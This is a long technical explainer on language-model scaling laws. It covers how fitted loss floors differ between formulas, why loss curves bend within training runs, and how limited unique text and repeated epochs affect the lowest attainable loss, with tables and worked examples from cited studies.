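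The fits gave the second result. For a validation set of web pages, books and academic papers, the fitted first term is exp(-0.021N^0.169 - 0.091) bits per character, where N is the number of parameters. It is about 0.45 for a billion parameters, 0.35 for 6.4 billion and 0.10 for a trillion. On logarithmic axes, the term's slope steepens from about -0.08 at 100 million parameters to -0.16 at 6.4 billion, while the slope of a power law above a floor can only get shallower. With unlimited parameters and data, the loss given by the whole formula falls to about 0.002 bits per character.

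Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on program code and fitted both formulas to their losses in *Scaling Laws for Code*. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.2193 and an average error of 1.03%. The Farseer formula gave a floor of about 0.0000008 and an average error of 0.82%. Whether most of the measured loss is permanent therefore depends on the formula, though the average errors differ by about 0.2 percentage points.

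They also trained three held-out models at 5.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, about twice the largest budget in the fit.

| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Hoffmann's formula | Farseer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

Hoffmann's formula predicted too high a loss all three times, as it would if its floor were too high. This is evidence against a floor of 0.2193, but only weak evidence for a floor near zero. The losses of all three models stayed above 0.25, and many floors between zero and 0.2193 could fit the same results.

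The Farseer limit also depends on an implausible extrapolation. In the code fit, the token exponent falls from about 0.21 for a model with 2.3 billion parameters to 0.05 for one with 100 billion, and it approaches zero as models grow further. More data would then barely reduce the loss of a sufficiently large model. The formula may describe the measured range well, but its behaviour at infinity follows from functions that *Predictable Scale* chose because they fitted small models.

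Luo and colleagues support the near-zero floor with an argument about finite datasets, but it describes how well a model could memorise its training data, whereas a scaling law concerns held-out text. In a window of 4,096 tokens, nearly every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in the training data, so within the dataset the next token is certain and its entropy is zero. A long record of fair coin flips also contains each sequence of 4,095 flips at most once, yet no model can bring its loss on new flips below ln 2.

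How well the Farseer formula performs depends on how it is fitted. *Predictable Scale* fitted it in stages, starting with the differences between runs, and reported an average error of 0.50% on larger or otherwise unfamiliar runs, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's formula. *Skaling* refitted both formulas to the Farseer runs with one optimiser. On held-out runs inside the grid, the Farseer formula had an error of 1.73%, compared with 0.77% for Hoffmann's. On larger models the errors were 2.37% and 1.48%, and on the largest runs they were about equal, at 2.4% to 2.5%. The Farseer formula's errors also varied much more than Hoffmann's with the choice of runs to fit. A formula with nine constants is harder for an optimiser to fit well, so the refit may understate what the Farseer formula can do. But the refit does show that the formula's advantage, and with it the case for a near-zero floor,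 depends partly on the fitting procedure.

### Can the entropy of text settle it?

If someone could measure the entropy of text without a scaling law, the floor would no longer be a free constant. Floors of 1.7 and 1.4 nats per token are 0.57 and 0.47 bits per character at the 4.3 characters per token of Kaplan's tokenizer, so the measurement would have to be accurate to well under 0.1 bits per character to distinguish them.

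The relevant quantity for the floor is the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next character given an unlimited amount of preceding text. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, notes that existing estimates of it converge extremely slowly and that nobody has established whether it is above zero. The entropy of a block of m characters is hm + G(m), where h is the entropy rate and G(m) grows more slowly than m. At the block lengths researchers can measure, G(m) can make up much of the total.

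Tanaka-Ishii counted repeated character sequences in novels and fitted their entropy with two formulas, a power of m and a power of log m. The second often fitted at least as well, but the two were hard to tell apart. Both formulas omitted the term hm because the data were insufficient to separate it reliably from G(m). In one novel of almost 600,000 characters, the longest repeated sequences were only about 60 characters, or about 14 tokens. A book is therefore too short to estimate the entropy rate from by counting repeats.

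Trained language models can use much longer contexts, and the loss of any model is an upper bound on the entropy of the text given what the model can see. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used this to derive the exponent for training data. Their argument has three steps:

- The correlation between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^(-b). With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is about D^(-1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)).
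- The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^(-g).
- A model that can use only the detectable distance therefore has an excess loss proportional to D^(-g/(2b)).

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of all the tokens within that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues measured b by counting pairs of tokens, and measured g from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. From these, they predicted exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed with the measured learning curves within the uncertainty.

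These exponents are at most about half the token exponent in the Chinchilla refit. A smaller exponent usually goes with a lower floor, so if web text behaved like Wikipedia, the theory would favour a curve more like B. But the comparison is weak, because the texts differ and the theory does not measure the limiting entropy. The researchers estimated g by fitting a power law to the raw losses at short contexts without subtracting a limit, so the predicted exponent already depends on an assumption about the floor. If the limit is well above zero, the true g is larger, and the predicted exponent should be larger too.

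The theory does explain why the entropy rate is so hard to reach. If g is 0.265, the value for Wikipedia, halving the distance to the entropy rate takes about 14 times as much context. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this only for contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, while current models have context windows of more than 100,000.

The floor of a scaling ladder therefore depends on the context the model can see as well as on the text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats the floor as the uncertainty that remains given that context, so supplying relevant context lowers it. For example, a reply to an email is easier to predict when the model can see the email. If entropy kept falling at the Wikipedia rate, the average excess over the entropy rate in a window of 131,072 tokens would be a third of that in a window of 2,048. A ladder with short windows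 could level off at a floor that longer windows would lower, and even knowing the exact entropy rate would not give that ladder's floor.

### Measurements that would tell the floors apart

A developer who wants to choose between A and B could train smaller models. The curves differ by 0.06 nats at 10^18 FLOPs and by 0.20 at 10^17, and runs of that size take little enough compute to repeat with different random seeds and to tune one by one. However, poor settings affect small models the most, and a simple power law is most likely to fail at that scale. If A fits better with the smallest runs included, the developer should check that it still does without them.

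A larger held-out run avoids this problem but takes more compute. At 10^22 FLOPs, ten times the top of the shared range, A and B differ by 0.027 nats, or about 13 times the measurement error of Porian and colleagues. At 10^23 they differ by 0.061 nats. A single model that reaches 1.69 nats on the same text, with the same tokenizer and window, would permanently rule out a floor of 1.7. No run can rule out a low floor as directly, because the loss can only stay above the predicted curve, and a slow power term or bad training could also explain that.

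A training run on code could test the two fits fairly clearly. At 150 tokens per parameter, the loss predicted by Luo and colleagues' Farseer fit drops below 0.2193, the floor of Hoffmann's formula, at a little over 10^23 FLOPs. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 0.24 at that point. The run would require a model with about 12 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens of code, about twice as many tokens as Luo and colleagues' training set contains.

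Researchers can also measure the exponent without estimating the floor. Subtracting the loss at one budget from the loss at another cancels the floor, and on a power law the drops shrink at a rate that depends only on γ. *Predictable Scale* compared runs of the same model size whose token counts differed by a factor of √2, and found that the drops followed a power law in the number of tokens. *Skaling* estimated derivatives of the loss for the same purpose. Between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, the loss should drop by 0.190 nats for A and 0.218 nats for B. Taking differences exposes a changing exponent that a fitted floor could hide, though it adds no information to the losses.

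Runs away from the compute-optimal frontier help separate the terms of the loss formula. Training small models on more and more tokens shows how much loss comes from their size, and training larger models on a small, fixed number of tokens shows how much comes from limited data. *Skaling* used only these two edges of the grid, which cut the compute for the ladder by a factor of about five to ten. With Hoffmann's formula, the error on the largest held-out runs then rose from 2.5% to 9.8% on the Farseer data and from 5.2% to 14.6% on the researchers' own data. With one extra constant for the interaction between parameters and tokens, the error stayed between 0.7% and 2.3% in all four cases. The edge runs are therefore useful only if the formula correctly combines the effects of model size and limited data.

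The last useful experiment is to train the same series of models with several context window lengths and score every model on the same tokens. If the fitted floor falls as the window grows, part of it comes from missing context. A floor that stayed the same from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens would be much better evidence of a real limit in the text than any single fit has provided.

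## Breaks within a single training run

A scaling ladder usually uses only each model's loss at the end of training. Each run also produces a curve of loss against training steps (one step is one update of the parameters), and these curves often bend sharply. In *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a paper on a small language model, the loss barely moved between roughly step 20,000 and step 68,461 because the schedule held the learning rate at its peak. An observer mistook this plateau for a stall, but nearly all the remaining improvement came once the rate began to fall.

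### Why a run can bend while the frontier does not

Within a run, model size is fixed and compute grows only because the model trains on more tokens. Along the frontier, model size grows too. If the learning rate is constant, every point on a run's curve is also the end of a shorter run, so the frontier is the lower edge of the curves for all model sizes drawn together. Each curve touches that edge around one compute budget and lies above it everywhere else. A bend in the part above the edge does not change the frontier.

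The simplest case is the plateau of a single model size. Under Hoffmann's formula, the loss of a model with 144 million parameters can never fall below 2.37 nats, but larger models achieve lower loss for the same compute before that limit matters.

### Loss deceleration

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues describe a much more abrupt bend in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters on the public training data of OLMo, a family of open language models. Each run lasted 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens, with a constant learning rate after a warm-up of 2,000 steps. They also analysed the training curves of two larger OLMo models.

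In every run the loss fell steeply for roughly 5,000 steps, then abruptly began to follow a much shallower line on log-log axes. The researchers call this slowdown loss deceleration. They measured it with the one-break formula of Caballero and colleagues.

| Model | Step of the break | Loss at the break | Slope after the break | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | -0.013 | 3.88 |
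| 78 million | 5,900 | 3.38 | -0.020 | 3.15 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | -0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | -0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | -0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | -0.053 | 2.03 |

Larger models reach the break at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. After the break, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9% for the smallest model and 2.4% for the 472-million-parameter model. The final losses of those two models differ by 1.08 nats, and about 80% of that gap already exists at the break. The OLMo models were trained with larger batches and longer passages, so they are only loosely comparable with the other six.

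The break is too sharp to be each model's ordinary approach to its own limit, which was a possible explanation because these fits had no floor. A power law above a floor is a special case of the one-break formula, with a transition width f equal to 1 divided by the exponent. An exponent of 0.28 would give an f of about 3.6, and most of the change in slope would take a several-million-fold increase in steps. The fitted widths are between 0.20 and 0.76. For the 144-million-parameter model, most of the change happens while the number of steps grows by a factor of about 4.5.

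Other tests link the break more to the optimisation process than to the text. With batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens, the 144-million-parameter model's improvement slowed after about 5,100 and 4,900 steps, or roughly 5 billion and 20 billion tokens. With a different optimizer, Muon, the break came at step 1,569 instead of step 5,650, though the runs became unstable afterwards. Lowering the learning rate over the run improved the final losses but did not remove the break.

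The frontier can touch these curves at their bends without bending itself. Where a curve touches the frontier, the two must have the same slope. The slope of the 144-million-parameter model's curve goes from about -0.21 to -0.023, while Hoffmann's frontier has a slope of about -0.07 at a similar loss. The curve can match that slope only within its bend. So deceleration is roughly the point at which more compute would lower the loss more if used to train a larger model, which has its own bend at a lower loss.

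### Progress that cancels out

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slow-down to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves the predictions for some tokens worsens them for others. To measure it, they compared each token's loss at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. Their interference score is

1 - |sum of all changes| / (sum of the sizes of all changes)

If improvements add up to 75 nats and deteriorations to 25, the net gain is 50 out of 100 and the score is 0.5. If they add up to 52.5 and 47.5, the score is 0.95.

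During deceleration the score rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts net progress tenfold. The average size of the changes also fell, from 0.75 to 0.5, but that reduces progress only 1.5-fold. The loss therefore falls more slowly mainly because the changes cancel each other out.

Mircea and colleagues trace the cancellation to the gradients. A token's gradient gives the direction in which moving the parameters changes its loss fastest. Around the break, the gradients of different tokens oppose each other almost completely when averaged over the parameters. They also considered whether the updates were overshooting, which would help some tokens and hurt others, but the loss changed almost linearly over the length of an update, and its curvature fell during deceleration. Larger models have more parameters on which the gradients still partly agree, which may be why they improve faster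 after the break.

The measurements establish the cancellation, but they are weaker evidence that it is the underlying cause. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual tokens must cancel exactly. For example, a model that correctly gives heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin cannot raise the probability of heads without doing worse on every tail. Strong cancellation can therefore result from a model nearing the best it can do. One comparison suggests that some of it is avoidable. Training with the AdEMAMix optimizer produced less cancellation after the break than training with the standard AdamW, and a steeper slope (-0.050 instead of -0.043).

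### Scaling collapse

The early slow-down comes after a similar number of steps in every run, but the rest of the curve has a shape that stretches with the length of the run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small images or the moves in chess games. They also trained simpler networks on an artificial task. They chose a compute-optimal length for each run and then rescaled its curve:

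- They fitted a power law plus a floor to the frontier and subtracted the floor from the curve.
- They divided compute by the run's total, so that every run ended at 1.
- They divided the reducible loss by its final value, so that this also ended at 1.

The curves from different model sizes then overlapped, which the researchers call scaling collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different model sizes differed less late in training than the original curves from repeated runs of the same model. Dividing by each run's own final loss helps cancel much of the noise, because a run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually also has a slightly high final loss.

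Hoffmann's formula shows why the curves should coincide when the learning rate is constant. On the frontier, the parameter penalty and the token penalty are in the ratio β to α. After a fraction x of a run's tokens, the parameter penalty already has its final value, and the token penalty is x^(-β) times its final value. The rescaled loss is therefore

(β + αx^(-β)) / (α + β)

With Hoffmann's exponents, every run's reducible loss is 1.50 times its final value after a tenth of the tokens and 1.12 times after half of them, whatever the model's size.

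Qiu and colleagues also prove that full collapse requires a power-law frontier once the floor is subtracted. Rescaling divides compute and loss by constants, which shifts a curve on log-log axes without changing its slope. If the shifted curves coincide, the original curves must all have the same slope at their end points. Each curve is tangent to the frontier at its end point, so the frontier has that same slope at every budget, which makes it a power law. Conversely, a power-law frontier guarantees only that the rescaled curves have the same slope at the end. They could still separate earlier in training.

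A break in the frontier should therefore disrupt the collapse. If α and β both fell to 0.20, the frontier exponent would fall from 0.154 to 0.10. Halfway through training, a run well past the break would then have 1.07 times its final reducible loss instead of 1.12. If the final reducible loss were 0.3 nats, the difference would be about 0.013 nats, several times the measurement error that Porian and colleagues reported.

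The proof does not cover schedules that take the learning rate to zero, because such a run stops exactly at its optimum and its curve need not have the same slope as the frontier there. Those schedules are common and give the tightest collapse. Qiu and colleagues explain this case with an approximate model of the noise in the updates, in which a schedule distorts the curves for all model sizes by the same factor.

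### Collapse does not measure the floor

Results from language models suggest that the value whose subtraction best aligns the loss curves may not be the floor. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, subtracting a value far from the fitted floor ruined the collapse. But Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that curves for models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters aligned best when they subtracted nothing. If the proof applied, this would mean that the raw loss follows a pure power law with no floor, but the proof does not apply because their learning rate decayed to zero.

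Bu and colleagues treat the subtracted value as a free constant, separate from the floor. They also exclude at least the first few hundred steps from the rescaling, because a transition at a fixed number of steps falls at different fractions of short and long runs. With both adjustments, their forecast of a 7-billion-parameter model's whole loss curve was off by 0.16% on average. Subtracting the fitted floor and keeping the early steps raised the error to 1.06%.

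Their formula separates the shape of a run from the frontier. At any given fraction of training, such as 30%, the models' losses follow a power law in compute with the same exponent as the final losses, but with a different height and floor. A bend at 30% of every run would not change that exponent. For Microsoft AI's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Bu and colleagues fitted the shape to a ladder of smaller models and to the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints. They combined this shape with Microsoft's own curve for the final losses to predict the remaining checkpoints, with an average error of 0.34% at about 130 times the ladder's compute.

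### What a failed collapse can reveal

Most failures of collapse come from poorly scaled training settings rather than a break in the frontier. Qiu and colleagues increased the number of chess tokens too quickly with model size, as N^1.2 instead of the optimal N^1.02. The frontier got only slightly worse, but the rescaled curves clearly separated. In another test, they used the same learning rate for every network instead of adjusting it for width. The smaller networks' final losses barely changed, but their rescaled curves no longer matched.

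Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse either. The models differ from one another in tokens per parameter and in the optimizer's timescale, which is roughly the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. Both affect the curve's shape, as does the learning-rate schedule. A researcher has to hold all three fixed before a failed collapse can count as evidence about the frontier.

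Bergsma and colleagues also used collapse to find a fault in their own training run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The model's smoothed loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but it had begun to drift from the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only at certain batch sizes per device. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

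Their larger models also drifted from the expected loss late in the longest runs, at 234 tokens per parameter. Loss on the training text fell faster than expected, but loss on held-out text matched expectations, so training loss alone would have wrongly suggested a bend toward faster improvement.

If a real break occurred with good settings throughout, the small models' curves should coincide, and the curves of models well past the break should coincide on a different line. Settings that become less suitable as scale increases would more likely spread the curves out gradually. A gradual break could look the same, so separated curves show where to investigate but don't identify the cause.

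### Abrupt steps for single tokens

The smooth part of a run's loss curve hides many small, sudden changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual held-out tokens, each in its own context. Typically the loss on a token stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then stayed low. A given token's loss dropped at similar times in three independent runs.

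Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. The model learned many tokens early and fewer later, with the number falling roughly as a power law. The drops in loss had similar shapes when aligned by learning time, so the slope of the average loss at any step depends mainly on how many tokens have learning times near that step.

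For example, suppose each token's loss drops by the same amount when the model learns that token, and the share of tokens still to be learned falls as t^(-0.3), where t is the number of steps. The model then learns 19% of the remaining tokens each time t doubles, and the average reducible loss follows the same power law even though no single token's loss does.

Separate fits to every token will inevitably add up to something like the total, so a harder test replaced all the individual drops with one shared shape. The reconstructed slope still closely matched the measured one. It also matched in 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model with different amounts of data, and in 60 runs of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. More tokens also pass their drop when the amount of data or the size of the model increases. None of these series follows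 the compute-optimal frontier, because each varies only one resource.

On this account, a straight loss curve is a less reliable basis for extrapolation. Researchers can measure a token's learning time only after its loss has dropped, so they can't tell from the past curve how many tokens are left to be learned in the next stretch of training. If that number fell faster than before, the average loss curve would bend.

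The supply also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens the model would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the held-out loss then fell 11% faster. But the curve fitted to the training loss on the new mixture levelled off at a higher loss.

### The one-third time law

Wang and colleagues explain the power law by the distribution of learning times in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a power law from the network's output layer, without any power law in the data, in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. The output layer gives each possible token a score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A token's probability is near 1 only if its score is far above the others.

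Let s be the overall spread of the scores, and suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase s. The model is then unsure only when the two best scores are close together. As s grows, the share of such cases shrinks as 1/s, and so does the reducible loss. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to s, so it shrinks as 1/s². Training increases s at a rate proportional to the gradient:

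ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ t, s ∝ t^(1/3), and the reducible loss ∝ t^(-1/3)

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When the learning rate is constant, this sum is proportional to the number of steps.

The law holds only in an intermediate regime, where the model's scores are well spread but still much less spread than the target requires. Before that, the loss falls differently, and close to the target it should fall exponentially. The loss curve can therefore change slope as a run enters or leaves this regime.

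Liu and colleagues tested the law on saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the remaining losses fell on nearly the same line, with exponents close to one third. Because a fitted constant can partly compensate for a wrong exponent, the agreement between models is stronger evidence than the exponent alone. The spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. The derivation does not explain why the loss kept falling after the spread stopped growing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parameters were changing direction instead of growing.

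*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) independently derived the same exponent for a one-layer network. In this model, lowering the learning rate reduces classification errors faster but slows the fall in loss. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to attention, the part of a transformer that selects relevant earlier tokens, because attention also uses softmax.

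Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, predicted smaller token exponents that differ between text datasets, so a universal exponent of one third cannot be right for all of them. Kühn and colleagues regard their mechanism as complementary to data-based explanations. If both operate, the slower one should eventually determine how fast the loss falls.

The law would fix only the token exponent, β. Combined with Hoffmann's parameter exponent, this would give a frontier exponent close to the one sixth that Liu and Gore predicted. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss might fall faster with an optimizer that is better at changing the direction of the parameters, or with an output layer that avoids scoring the whole vocabulary at once.

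## Running out of fresh text

The token exponent describes how much a developer gains from more text, so it matters only while there is more text to find. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold. The compute-optimal number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the text needed roughly doubles every year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise describes web data as growing roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially.

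A developer who runs out of new text can still train a larger model or repeat the same text (each full pass is an epoch). Both lower the loss for a while and then stop helping. U is the number of unique tokens, and D is still the total number of training tokens, including repeats.

### Which resource is scarce

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of their data. They divided the curve of error against data size into three regions. In the first, the network has so little data that it can only guess, so the curve is flat. On ImageNet this region lasted until about 25 pictures per category. In the second, error falls as a power law, with an exponent of 0.066 for models that predict words. In the third, the curve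 flattens towards its floor, though they reached this region only on toy problems.

Small speech models can stop improving even when given more recordings. One with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while much larger models kept improving.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, give a theory of how loss changes when data is scarce and parameters are plentiful, or the reverse. As the scarce resource grows, the loss follows a power law whose exponent depends on the data and usually lies between 0 and 1. They call this regime resolution-limited. They picture the data as points on a d-dimensional surface, which the network divides into small regions. Halving the regions' width takes 2^d times as much data or as many parameters, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d.

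If only the plentiful resource grows, the loss approaches a limit set by the scarce one. Near that limit, the remaining gap comes from random variation between training sets or networks, and it shrinks as 1/x, where x is the amount of data or the width of the network. In this variance-limited regime, the exponent of 1 does not depend on the data. Measured in parameters instead of width, the exponent is still 1 for a linear model but about 0.5 for a deep network, where the number of parameters grows as the square of the width. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) confirms that in linear models the exponent for the scarce resource always depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1.

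The theory therefore predicts that the loss curve of a developer with a fixed amount of text will quickly level off above the true floor. In 2024 this still looked like a side issue. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the variance-limited regime as having little relevance as long as data and parameters both keep growing, but makes an exception for a shortage of data.

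### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) published the first large study of repeating training text in language models, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In some experiments they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and number of epochs. In others they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

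They assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. With R repetitions after the first pass, the text is then worth

D' = U + U · R\* · (1 - e^(-R/R\*))

fresh tokens, and D' takes the place of D in Hoffmann's formula. The fit gave R\* = 15.4. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4. A similar expression limits the benefit of parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens, with a constant of 5.3.

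Training on the same text for four epochs works almost as well as using fresh text, but it delays the shortage by only two years. It supplies four times as many tokens, enough for 16 times the compute on the compute-optimal frontier, and compute that grows fourfold a year increases that much in two years.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and, for each run, found how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the average would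 fall to half after about 25 epochs.

Part of the difference arises because Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs whose loss had started to rise. They did so because their formula allows extra epochs and parameters to stop helping but not to increase the loss. In those runs the model was overfitting, or learning details of the training text that do not occur in new text. Among the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single epoch.

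Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat the harm from repetition as a separate penalty. Hoffmann's formula counts repeated tokens in full, but the simplest version of theirs adds P · R · N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repetitions and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. They trained the configurations that three formulas recommended for 500 million unique tokens. The table gives their results, converted to nats.

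| Formula used to choose the run | Loss at 10^19 FLOPs | Loss at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's formula | 2.94 (390 million parameters, 8 epochs) | 3.02 (700 million, 10 epochs) |
| Fading value of repetition | 2.93 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 2.96 (950 million, 7 epochs) |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.92 (700 million, 5 epochs) | 2.88 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

Doubling the compute made the model worse under the first two formulas. A researcher who saw only those losses could conclude that scaling had stopped working, even though using the same compute and text differently still lowered the loss.

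### The effective floor

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which the shortage of text produces its own floor:

L = E + (L₀ - E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it is ln 50,257, or 10.825 nats. The first two terms of h penalize too few parameters and too little training, as in Hoffmann's formula. The third penalizes overfitting, and it grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. The loss is close to E plus a multiple of h when h is small, and levels off at L₀ when h is very large.

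Unlimited training removes only the second term. A larger model reduces the first term but increases the third, so their sum is smallest at a critical size. The loss at that size is the effective floor for U unique tokens. This floor is higher than E, and models above the critical size do worse even with unlimited compute.

The constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues allow a worked example. With N in units of 450 million parameters, D in units of 17.4 billion tokens and U in units of 795 million tokens, they are E = 2.114 and

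h = 0.090 N^(-0.391) + 0.011 D^(-0.929) + 0.032 N^(0.793) U^(-0.852)

With a billion unique tokens and unlimited epochs, the best model size is the one at which the two competing penalties, each multiplied by its exponent, are equal, as on the compute-optimal frontier. That size is about 700 million parameters, where the first and third terms are 0.076 and 0.037. Then h is 0.113, h/(1 + h) is 0.102, and the loss is 2.114 + 8.711 × 0.102, or 3.00 nats. A model a tenth of that size could reach 3.52 nats, and one ten times as large could reach only 3.93.

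| Unique tokens | Critical model size | Effective floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 130 million | 3.66 |
| 1 billion | 700 million | 3.00 |
| 10 billion | 3.7 billion | 2.60 |
| 100 billion | 19 billion | 2.38 |

Each tenfold increase in unique text cuts the distance to E by a little under half. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the data has 8.7 billion parameters.

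These floors are rough. On held-out runs with larger compute budgets, the formula's typical error was 6%, or 0.18 nats at a loss of 3, compared with 8% for the older formula with fading repetition. The older formula also implies an effective floor, because it limits the value of both repetitions and parameters. With its published constants, that floor is about 4.0 nats for 100 million unique tokens and 2.8 for a billion, compared with 3.66 and 3.00 above, even though both formulas were fitted to largely the same runs.

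The two newer accounts also disagree about epochs. In Bryant and Liu's formula, more epochs never raise the loss, because the formula describes the lowest loss reached at any point in training. Chai and Xiong instead use the loss at the end of each run. For a billion unique tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, or about 10^19 FLOPs. Within the range they tested, every way of using more compute than that raised the loss.

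### Lower limits from the same text

All these fits describe one way of training. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited and the training method could change.

One standard method is to tune the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. With this method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so there was a critical size beyond which adding parameters raised the loss. The best loss this method reached was 3.75 nats.

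They then also tuned the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best values ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. The loss now fell steadily with size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, and they no longer found a critical size in the range they tested. The exponent is close to the value of 1 that Bahri and colleagues derive for linear models and about twice their value for deep networks, but four model sizes are too few to choose between the two values.

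Finally, they trained several models of the same size from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The limiting loss was lower for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models than for a single model of unlimited size, and making the ensemble's members larger lowered it further.

| Method | Lowest loss from 200 million tokens | Text the standard method would need to match it |
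|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not reported |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last figure is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves, so it could be off by more than the 0.02-nat difference that Kim and colleagues found between repeats of the weight-decay fit. The gain itself does not depend on extrapolation, because an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. A single small model can also keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained one 300-million-parameter model on it together with the original 200 million tokens. That model reached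 a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble.

Other groups confirm the effect of weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and found that stronger weight decay lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

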